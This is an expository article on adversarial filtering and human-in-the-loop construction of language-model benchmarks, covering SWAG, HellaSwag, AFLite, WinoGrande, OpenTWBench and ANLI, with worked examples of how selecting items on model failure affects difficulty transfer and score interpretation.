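# Adversarial filtering of benchmark items and how far their difficulty transfers across language models

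## Benchmark items, difficulty and the reasons for selecting on failure

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. People who build benchmarks often start with more candidate questions than they need. Many then run an existing model on the candidates and discard those it gets right, a practice known as adversarial filtering. In a similar method, human-in-the-loop collection, people write questions while seeing a model's answers and keep trying until the model fails. Both methods guarantee that the benchmark is hard for at least one model, but its difficulty for other models has to be measured.

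An item is one question and its answer key. The source pool is the full set of items before any selection. The reference model is the model whose failures determine which items are kept, and the filtered set consists of those items. A held-out model is one that was not used in the selection.

### The table behind every score

Any evaluation of this kind produces a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, calls this table a response matrix. Its examples include 48 models by 12,257 items for the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, and 134 systems by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues. Real tables also have empty cells. The lab's page on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert questions screened against existing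 models, covers 19 systems and 1,792 items but has results in only 39% of the cells.

A model's accuracy is the average of its row, and an item's failure rate is one minus the average of its column. Comparing two rows cell by cell shows how often two models have the same result on an item, which can differ a great deal between pairs of models with the same accuracy.

A good case comes from Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, who analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239, a difference of 14. Yet on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. Those three counts fix the whole comparison:

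| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi right | 2,167 | 1,086 | 3,253 |
| Phi wrong | 1,072 | 1,436 | 2,508 |
| Total | 3,239 | 2,522 | 5,761 |

The joint failure rate, meaning the share of items that both models get wrong, is 1,436 out of 5,761, or 24.9%. On its own that number is hard to read, because two weak models will fail many items together by chance. Here chance alone would give 43.5% × 43.8%, about 19.1%. Error correlation corrects for this. If the two models fail a share p and a share q of the items, and fail a share J together, it is

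(J − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)),

which is the ordinary correlation between two rows of ones and zeros. It is 0 when the failures are independent, and 1 when both models fail exactly the same items. For this pair it comes to about 0.24. Other pairs lie much closer together: Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so as to avoid any pair with a correlation of 0.8 or more, and the highest value left in their panel was still 0.78.

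The literature also uses "correlated errors" to mean that models choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on items both got wrong. On one leaderboard they did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. This is strong evidence that models share misconceptions, but it doesn't measure the correlation above, because two models could fail exactly the same items while choosing different wrong options.

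### Two definitions of difficulty

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is its failure rate over a stated set of models. The rate depends on which models are in the set, since an item that 80% of small models fail may be one that every large model passes. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *ADVSCORE*, a paper on measuring how adversarial a dataset is, rejected the plain share of correct answers partly because it depends so heavily on who takes the test. The rate is also less precise when the set is small. With 20 models failing independently, an item whose true failure rate is 50% will show a measured rate that is typically off by about 11 percentage points. A filter that uses a single reference model has a sample of one for each item, so the measured rate can only be 0% or 100%.

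The other definition comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives every model an ability and every item a difficulty, both on the same scale, and links them by a formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

The chance of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, about 90% when ability exceeds difficulty by 2.2, and about 30% when ability falls short by 0.85. This is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. A computer program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed table. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies the model with language models as the test-takers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report published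 by the US standards agency NIST, also uses statistical models to estimate item difficulty.

Fitting a formula does not make up for missing data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those estimated from large samples of human test-takers.

The formula makes the strong assumption that each item has the same difficulty for every model, so the same items are hardest for all models, and the models differ only in ability. It also assumes that a model's answers are independent of one another once ability and difficulty are known, which can easily be false when several questions are about the same passage. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that, if these assumptions hold, the number of right answers contains all the information in the table about a model's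 ability, so a plain accuracy score loses none of it. It also shows that the ratio of two models' odds of success on the same item depends only on their abilities, because the difficulty cancels out. Harder items would therefore lower both models' scores without changing their order, apart from chance, provided nobody had picked the items by looking at either model's answers.

The order of difficulty is not exactly the same for every language model. Web of Lies, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks that Luo and colleagues studied, has 122 items whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". A model called BgGPT got all of the "Yes" items right and all of the "No" items wrong, and another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. No single ordering of the 250 items by difficulty fits both. A common extension, the two-parameter model, also gives each item a slope, so that some items separate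 strong language models from weak ones more sharply than others. It does not fit these results either, because it still gives the abler language model the better chance on every item.

These are extreme cases from a leaderboard of open models, and a model that answered "Yes" (or "No") to everything would produce the same pattern. For benchmark data in general, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to the same textbook reports that one- and two-parameter models fit well. The two findings are compatible, because a shared order of difficulty can account for most of a table while individual models depart from it on particular items. Those departures matter for selection by failure, because a reference model's failure on an item may reflect the shared difficulty or only that model's own weakness.

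### Why anyone selects on failure

One reason to select items that models fail is benchmark saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They built an index from the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by its standard error, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

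That count depends on how the formula treats the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues computed the error as though a test of n items had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a test of 10,000 items with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90%, this gives an index of 0.78, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the gap between the two scores is about five standard errors and the index is practically zero. When they recomputed the index using the full number of items, the ordering of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band. The finding that some benchmarks are far more saturated than others is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

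Recent reports on frontier models tend to use harder tests, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The paper says that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It notes that a developer may also drop a benchmark for reasons of cost or positioning.

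Saturation need not be a fault, because models that pass a valid test can do the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. It becomes a problem when people believe that real differences remain and the test no longer detects them. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes an early case. In 2019, the organisers of SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks, asked researchers to submit tasks. They had to leave out most of the submissions because the language model BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. The organisers were also selecting on failure, but they selected whole tasks instead of single items. By the time Bowman and Dahl wrote, newer models had effectively saturated all eight tasks on which BERT had done poorly.

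Easy items also waste money. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 of their 20,986 items, about 8%, because every generative model in the panel gave the same answer, which in most cases was the right one. Such items can't distinguish between those models, but dropping them adds no information. Suppose two models get 960 and 970 of 1,000 items right, and a benchmark builder removes 900 that both got right. The scores become 60% and 70%. The gap grows from one point to ten, but the evidence for it is still a net difference of ten items. The benchmark becomes more informative only if the builder spends the savings on new hard items.

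The other motive is to remove accidental cues that make an item solvable without the skill it is supposed to test. For example, if the writers of a four-option quiz took more care over the correct answers, the correct option might usually be the longest. A program could then beat the 25% expected from guessing by always picking the longest option, without reading the questions. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *AI Model Evaluation*, models often succeeded on benchmarks through learned statistical shortcuts rather than generalisation. Bowman and Dahl hold that a valid test must be free enough of artifacts that no system can come near human performance without the intended skill. This concern led to both AFLite, an algorithm for deleting predictable items, and HellaSwag, a benchmark with machine-chosen wrong endings.

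Removing accidental cues and restoring headroom call for different reference models, though people who filter do not always separate the two aims. Removing cues requires a weak model, ideally one given only the answer options, because any items it gets right are probably right for a bad reason. Restoring headroom requires the strongest model available, but such a model gets many items right because it has the skill being tested, and the filter discards those items along with the flawed ones.

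Bowman and Dahl raised a broader objection to the method, arguing that items current models fail are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They were especially worried that a new model can score well on a filtered set either by making fewer errors than the reference model or just by making different ones, because filtering has removed the items that would expose the new errors. How much this matters in practice depends on how much models' errors differ.

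### A pool of 1,000 items

An invented pool of 1,000 items, 700 easy and 300 hard, makes it possible to compute these effects. Every model has a 10% chance of failing any easy item and a 70% chance of failing any hard one, and within each class the models fail independently of one another. Every answer key is correct, and no model has weaknesses of its own. In the one-parameter formula, all models have the same ability, say 0, and the difficulty is about −2.2 for the easy items and about 0.85 for the hard ones.

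| | Items | Chance of failure | Expected right | Expected wrong | Expected wrong for both of two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 10% | 630 | 70 | 7 |
| Hard | 300 | 70% | 90 | 210 | 147 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 28% | 720 | 280 | 154 |

Every such model scores 72%, with chance variation of about one percentage point in a single run. Two such models both fail 15.4% of the items, whereas independent failures across the whole pool would give 28% × 28%, or 7.8%. Their error correlation is (0.154 − 0.0784) / (0.28 × 0.72) = 0.375. The correlation is zero within the easy items and within the hard items, so all of it comes from mixing items that every model tends to pass with items that every model tends to fail.

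Suppose one of these models is the reference model, and the 280 or so items it failed become a new benchmark. On its recorded answers, the reference model scores zero there by construction. If a held-out model also scored 72% on the source pool, the difficulty transfer is how far its score falls on the new benchmark. That depends on how many of the 280 failures were due to the items and how many to the particular reference model. Selecting on failure could also distort conclusions drawn from the new scores, including whether two models share more or fewer of their errors than on the source pool, whether the better of two models still scores higher, and how much of a rise in scores from one year to the next is progress.

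## Automatic filters: replacing wrong options and removing easy items

Researchers call at least three procedures adversarial filtering. SWAG and HellaSwag keep their questions and replace the wrong options. AFLite deletes items whose answers a simple classifier can predict. Pass-rate filters, such as the one behind the Taiwanese benchmark OpenTWBench, delete items that existing models answer correctly. All three lower scores without anyone having to write hard questions, but they produce different kinds of difficulty.

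### Replacing the wrong endings

SWAG consists of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives the start of a caption, for example that a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, and four possible endings. The right ending usually comes from the video's real next caption. The wrong endings were the harder part to produce, because people who write wrong answers by hand tend to leave annotation artifacts. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, generated them by machine and selected among them with this procedure:

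1. A small language model, the generator, writes 1,023 different endings for each caption. Nine of them serve as the item's current wrong endings.
2. A program splits the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, on the training items to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In each test item it looks for easy wrong endings, meaning those that the discriminator scores below the real one. It swaps two of them for unused endings with higher scores.
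5. It makes a new random split, trains the discriminator again, and continues until the discriminator's accuracy settles.

Each round splits the items anew, so the discriminator is always tested on items it did not train on and can't succeed by memorising them. The repeated splitting also makes the finished dataset hard however later users divide it into training and test items.

The discriminator was a deliberately weak combination of four classifiers that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its word choice and the probability a language model assigned it. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then ranked each real ending against five of the surviving generated ones. Zellers and colleagues used the real ending as the correct answer only if it ranked first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. On the resulting dataset, the best model they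 tested scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 88%.

BERT soon scored over 86%. To find out why, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested it on damaged versions of SWAG:

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each in random order | 60.4% |
| Guessing | 25% |

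Even with no context and scrambled endings, BERT did slightly better than the best earlier model had done on intact items. Predicting what happens next requires knowing what happened before, so most of BERT's success came from recognising machine-written text rather than from the intended skill.

A stronger discriminator alone would not have solved the problem, because this kind of filter can only choose from the generator's endings, which limits how hard the items can become. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the discriminator, its accuracy stalled at about 75% because the old generator's endings were so unlike human writing that any selection of them was easy to detect. With endings from GPT, a much better generator, the same procedure lowered BERT-Large's accuracy to below 30%.

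HellaSwag used GPT to generate wrong endings and BERT-Large as the discriminator. Its contexts came from video captions and the how-to website WikiHow. On the WikiHow items, BERT-Large's accuracy started at 70–90%. Filtering reduced it to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Accuracy stayed higher for longer endings because they contained more evidence of machine generation. HellaSwag used two-sentence endings for these items.

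Endings that fool a classifier may also be reasonable. After filtering, BERT-Large scored 25.5% on HellaSwag's caption items, but people scored only 60%. Over several rounds, HellaSwag then replaced generated endings that crowdworkers had judged realistic, and it kept the 25,000 caption items and 45,000 WikiHow items on which people agreed most. Human accuracy on captions rose to 94%, and BERT's accuracy rose as well. HellaSwag's difficulty therefore results from two opposing selections, one for endings that a model mistakes for correct and the other for endings that people reject.

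On the finished test set BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best result of any model tested, and people scored 95.6%. The 2019 paper extrapolated from the models of the time and estimated that human-level performance would take about a billion GPU-hours of training unless algorithms improved. In September 2026 Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues measured 95.5%, about the same as people, for Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026). They gave Jev no examples but could not rule out that its training data included the questions. Small models still score lower. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report, gives about 79% for Qwen3 8B and 80% for Qwen3.5 9B, neither of them tuned to follow instructions.

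### Deleting predictable items: AFLite

AFLite removes some items from a dataset and leaves the text of the rest unchanged. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles that experts had written in pairs. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and changing that one word changes the answer from trophy to suitcase. Models had scored about 90% on a version of the challenge, but it was unclear whether they understood the sentences or had found another way to get the answer.

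Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, and other crowdworkers' checks reduced them to 53,000. AFLite then works as follows:

1. Set a small part of the data aside, train a language model on it, and discard that part. Use the model to turn every other item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Draw a random training set from the items. Train a linear classifier, which does little more than take a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the correct option. Record its predictions for all items outside the training set. Do this many times with new random draws.
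3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its recorded predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, but only those whose score reaches a cut-off.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when a round deletes fewer than the fixed number, or when too few items are left.

For WinoGrande, the embeddings came from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, fine-tuned on 5,000 items and validated on another 1,000. Each round trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 items each and removed at most 500 items, using a cut-off of 0.75. Filtering reduced the dataset from about 47,000 items to 12,282.

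As an invented example of the algorithm, suppose there are 100 items with two options each. In 40 of them, a positive word appears next to the blank, and the answer is option 1 in 32 of those 40. The other 60 have no such word, and their answers are split evenly between the two options. Each classifier trains on a random half of the items, and each round deletes at most six items. The embedding records only whether the positive word is present, so a classifier can learn only which answer is more common with the word and which is more common without it. If there is a tie, it guesses at random.

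| Round | Word present, answer 1 | Word present, answer 2 | Predictability score of the answer-1 items | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 0.98 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 0.86 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 |

In round 5 the word no longer helps predict the answer. The score falls below one half because the item being predicted is never in the training half. For an answer-1 item, the training half is therefore drawn from seven other answer-1 items and eight answer-2 items. The 60 items without the word score about 0.45 for the same reason, so AFLite keeps them in every round. It stops with 76 items. The accuracy of the rule "positive word, so option 1" has fallen from 80% to 50%.

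The slow pace matters because a filter that deleted every item above the cut-off at once would remove all 32 in the first round. In the eight exceptions that remained, the positive word would always point to option 2. A model trained on them could learn that reversed cue and do well again.

This may partly explain a result from Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), whose *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* generalised AFLite to other datasets. They applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 62.6% after the full procedure and 72.1% when they deleted the same number of items in a single pass with a single model.

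The cues that AFLite found in WinoGrande were often like the one in the example. In one deleted pair, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model can match the positive word to the thing the monkey loved without working out the situation. Sakaguchi and colleagues also used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the embeddings of "option 1" and "option 2" items were. AFLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12, while random deletion left it at 2.51. A filter based on single words reduced it only to 2.42, because the pattern was in the structure of the sentences.

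### Does AFLite remove only shortcuts?

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data in which they knew both the true task and the shortcut. They arranged points in concentric rings, and classifiers had to identify which ring each point belonged to. A linear classifier can't do this from position alone, because no straight line separates one ring from another. They then gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed the answer. The linear classifier now scored between 74% and 84%, depending on how far apart the rings were. After AFLite filtered the data, it scored between 51% and 53%, close to guessing. A more flexible classifier, which could solve the real task, lost only 6 to 13 points.

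The results for real text are harder to interpret. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% after AFLite filtering. Filtering shrank the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but a random sample of the same size still gave 88.3%, so the smaller set explains only about four points of the fall. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Guessing would give about a third, so filtering weakened that shortcut but did not eliminate it. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, though it should have stayed about the same if AFLite removed only shortcuts.

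The filter can also remove easy items that test the intended skill. In one deleted SNLI item, the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the second says that a man smiles. The first clearly implies the second, and recognizing such implications is the skill SNLI is meant to test. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard genuinely easy examples. This can happen because the embeddings come from a capable model already trained on part of the task, so they can encode some of the sentences' meaning as well as their style, and a linear classifier will use either.

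### WinoGrande then and now

After training on 40,938 items, most of which AFLite had filtered out, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered WinoGrande test set, while people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa trained only on the 9,248 training items that AFLite kept, it did no better than guessing. The gap between RoBERTa and people therefore depends heavily on how much training the model receives.

AFLite also broke up many of the pairs, because it scores each sentence separately and can delete one while keeping the other. In a pair, the shared part of the two sentences can't give away the answer, because the answer differs between them. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions in the filtered set are unpaired. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half, and adds that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the original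 requirements for a Winograd schema. It also reports that a system called UNICORN had by then reached 91.2%, but doesn't treat this as evidence of much progress in common sense.

Later scores depend a good deal on how the test is run. The answers to the test set are not public, so researchers generally use the 1,267 validation items. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given a few worked examples, and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B. Deußer and colleagues measured 91.4% for Jev without examples. Qwen3.8-27B was 15.1 points lower, at about 76%, which is below RoBERTa's 2019 score. But RoBERTa had trained on tens of thousands of WinoGrande questions, while Qwen had to answer immediately with its reasoning mode off. Model designers still use WinoGrande and HellaSwag as quick tests. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), for example, uses both to compare variants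 of an architecture.

### Filtering only the evaluation items

The original AFLite filters a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Future test items therefore help train the classifiers used to decide which other items stay, and later models are trained on filtered data. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed the algorithm to study the effect of filtering on evaluation alone.

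Their version runs AFLite on the training set as usual. In every round, the same classifiers also predict the answers to the evaluation items, which they never train on. The filter immediately removes any evaluation item whose score reaches the cut-off, with no limit on the number removed per round. The models under test still train on the unfiltered training set.

Without the limit, more than half of the evaluation items disappeared in the first round with most of the 18 reference models that Phang and colleagues tried. In the example with the positive word, an evaluation set with the same make-up would lose all 32 answer-1 items at once and keep the eight exceptions. A model that had learned the cue from the unfiltered training set would get all eight wrong, which is worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to the weakest models in their study. More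 broadly, they found that filtering with stronger reference models generally lowered scores but made the ranking of models unstable.

### Keeping what a panel gets wrong

A pass-rate filter is much simpler. It runs one or more finished models on the items and counts how many answer each item correctly. If it uses several models, called a reference panel, it also needs a rule for how many of them must fail an item for that item to be kept.

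Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, used such a filter for a set of questions about everyday life in Taiwan. The language model gpt-oss-120b drafted four-option questions from a reference work written by volunteers. A second model checked each answer against the source paragraph, and 256 of 2,939 drafts failed. The generator had put the right answer in position A 84% of the time, so the researchers also shuffled the options. Afterwards, always choosing A scored 24.9% and always choosing the longest option scored 26.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The source pool had 2,665 items after all checks.

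The reference panel consisted of seven open-weight models with between 27 billion and 675 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-120b, which had drafted the questions. The project kept every item that at least one of the seven models failed, including any that all seven failed. That left 1,696 items, and the project fixed the selection on August 24, 2026.

For the panel's own members, the effect on scores is simple arithmetic. The filter removed 969 items, and by definition each of the seven models had answered all of them correctly. A member's new score is therefore

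(its number of right answers on the source pool − 969) / 1,696.

Removing the 969 items that every panel member answered correctly lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 73.9% (about 1,969 right answers) to 59.0% (1,000 of 1,696), and Mistral-Large's from 83.9% to 74.6%. The gap between them widened from about 10 points to nearly 16, but the difference is still about 266 right answers. The panel members' order can't change, because each loses the same number of right answers. A held-out model's new score can't be calculated from its old one in this way, because it may have failed some of the deleted items. Huang and colleagues tested held-out models by leaving out one panel member at a time and found that the ranking carried over, although within about six weeks newer models were scoring above the panel's range.

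The rule for how many models must fail matters as much as the choice of panel. For the invented pool of 700 easy and 300 hard items, with failure rates of 10% and 70%, the expected results are:

| An item stays if | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Share of hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference model fails it | 70 | 210 | 75% |
| At least 1 of 7 models fails it | 365 | 300 | 45% |
| At least 4 of 7 models fail it | 2 | 262 | 99% |
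| All 7 models fail it | 0 | 25 | 100% |

Adding models to the panel makes an "at least one" rule more lenient, because one wrong answer from any model is enough to keep an easy item. With seven models, the chance that at least one misses an easy item is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The rule keeps 665 of the 1,000 items in the invented pool, and most of them are easy. OpenTWBench kept a similar share, 64%. Real items surely don't fall into two distinct classes, but the calculation suggests that many of the 1,696 may be items that one model happened to miss. In the invented pool, a majority rule would separate the two classes almost perfectly. Requiring all seven models to fail would also exclude the easy items, but it would discard more than 90% of the hard ones.

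### What a low score means after each filter

Researchers don't always distinguish replacing wrong options from removing easy items. Phang and colleagues, for example, list SWAG and HellaSwag among datasets that use a model to filter out easy examples, although the central step in building both was replacing wrong endings. Sakaguchi and colleagues do distinguish the two methods, noting in passing that they have different goals and are difficult to compare directly.

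A filter that keeps only one model's recorded failures leaves that model with a score of zero. HellaSwag and WinoGrande were filtered differently, and their reference models still answer many of the items correctly. BERT-Large, the discriminator for HellaSwag, scored 47.3% after training on the finished items. RoBERTa, which supplied the embeddings for WinoGrande, scored 79.1%.

| Procedure | What it selects | Why something is selected |
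|---|---|---|
| SWAG, HellaSwag | Wrong endings | A discriminator finds them more plausible than the endings they replace |
| AFLite | Items | Linear classifiers can't reliably predict the answer from the embedding |
| Pass-rate filter | Items | Enough reference models gave a wrong answer |

A low score on HellaSwag in 2019 meant that a model could not tell generated endings from real ones. After AFLite filtering, a low score means that the model can no longer use the patterns that made the removed items predictable, and some of those patterns may have reflected real skill. Whether AFLite keeps an item also depends on the rest of the dataset. In the worked example, 32 items had the same embedding and the same answer, and AFLite deleted 24 and kept eight. The choice of those eight was arbitrary, and AFLite might have kept all 32 if the dataset had a different balance of answers.

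A pass-rate filter evaluates each item separately and doesn't account for why a model failed. The item may require a rare fact, or the model may have made a mistake on something it usually gets right. OpenTWBench's scoring program also marked an answer wrong if the program could not find the chosen letter in the required format. Items with errors in their answer keys are especially likely to remain after filtering, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong.

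The choice of method also affects whether difficulty transfer can be measured. After AFLite or a pass-rate filter, a researcher can test a held-out model on both the source pool and the surviving items. HellaSwag's filter replaced wrong endings, so the fair comparison is between the same contexts with their initial endings and with their final ones. Comparing scores on SWAG and HellaSwag does not isolate the effect of filtering. The best of the original SWAG models scored 59.2% on SWAG and 33.3% on HellaSwag, but the drop also reflects HellaSwag's better generator, longer texts and new source of contexts.

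## Questions written or submitted until models fail

In human-in-the-loop collection, writers can probe the reference model for weaknesses and use its answers to decide what to write next. The model therefore influences which questions people write, as well as which ones are kept. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) distinguish this approach from filtering, which is a separate stage, usually run after the writing is finished.

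### How a writer differs from a filter

A writer who learned nothing from the feedback would in effect be drawing items at random from the invented pool of 700 easy and 300 hard items. The reference model would fail about 28% of them, and 75% of those failed items would be hard, just as with a filter.

Suppose the reference model, unlike other models, fails every question about people's ages. If 10 of the 700 easy items are about ages, a filter keeps all ten, but they make up only about 3.5% of the roughly 289 items that survive. A writer who notices the weakness can produce as many age questions as they like. If half of the writer's attempts are about ages and the other half resemble the rest of the pool, age questions will make up 78% of the finished benchmark. Other models of the same general ability would get 90% of the age questions right.

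Adaptation can also improve transfer. A writer might work out what makes the hard items hard for every model and aim half of all attempts at that. The success rate would then rise from 28% to 40%, and the share of hard items in the benchmark from 75% to 87.5%. So the method could produce difficulty that transfers worse or better than a filter's, depending on what the writers discover.

Writing questions until a model fails also makes difficulty transfer harder to measure, because there is no ready-made pool of unfiltered questions for comparison. The closest substitute is the set of attempted questions that the reference model answered correctly, but people wrote many of those after seeing that model's earlier answers. A cleaner comparison would use questions that similar writers produced under the same instructions without access to a model.

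### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied the method to natural language inference, the task that SNLI tests. Their benchmark is usually called ANLI. Each writer received a short text, called the context, and a target label. The writer then had to produce a sentence that was definitely correct given the context, definitely incorrect, or neither, depending on the label. Collection went as follows:

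1. The writer submits a sentence, and the interface shows the probability that the model assigns to each of the three labels.
2. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again, up to a limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. If the model chooses another label, the writer explains why they think it went wrong.
4. Two other people label the pair. If both agree with the writer, it counts as a verified failure. If they disagree with each other, a third person breaks the tie. The verifiers can overrule the writer's label, and the researchers discard any pair that remains in dispute.

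The probabilities are more useful to a writer than knowing only whether the model was right or wrong. If changing one word lowers the probability of the correct label from 95% to 60%, the model still gets the item right, but the writer knows which change to build on. Writers also earned a bonus for every failure that other people confirmed, which gave them a reason to persist.

In one item, the context reports the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the writer wrote that another individual "laid waste to" him. This follows from the context, but the model chose "neither". The writer guessed that the model had not recognised the phrase.

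Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each with a stronger reference model:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | BERT-Large | A set of RoBERTa models | A set of RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar dataset | The same, plus the fact-checking dataset FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to texts and others |
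| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test items | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
| Attempts on which the model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Attempts that were verified failures | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean tries per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, the system picked a model at random for each turn from a set that differed only in their random seeds. This made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of a single model. The models in each set shared a design and training data, so writers could still exploit any weakness that came from those.

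The development and test sets contain only verified failures, but the training sets also contain the attempts that the model got right. At the rates above, only about 16,000 of ANLI's 169,000 items are verified failures. Each round's training data was then used to train the next reference model, so writers in round 2 faced a model already trained on examples that had fooled the round 1 model.

The share of verified failures fell by more than half between the first two rounds. It rose slightly in round 3, which added new kinds of text, but fell again to 6.9% on Wikipedia contexts alone.

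Comparing the two failure rates in the table shows that other people confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in round 1 but only 49% in rounds 2 and 3. When the reference model makes few mistakes, the writer's own mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements between the two. Without verification, about half of the apparent failures in the later rounds would have had unconfirmed labels.

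### One task, three reference models

ANLI's rounds differ in several ways, including the texts and the number of tries. Bartolo and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the reference model. They started from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is copied from the passage. For each passage, the writer asked a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then gave its own answer. The interface displayed a warning that the AI was "quite smart" and an instruction to avoid using the passage's words.

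A program decided who had won by computing the word overlap, or F1 score, between the writer's answer and the model's. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer and the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's. The model won if the score was above 40%. If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the shares would be 2/3 and 1 and the F1 score would be 80%, so the writer would have to try again.

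The researchers did this separately with BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and BiDAF, an older model without BERT's large-scale pretraining. Each run produced 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The datasets from the three runs are together known as AdversarialQA.

| Reference model | BiDAF | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers on ordinary SQuAD questions | 65.5% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
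| How often writers beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Other people's F1 on the test questions | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

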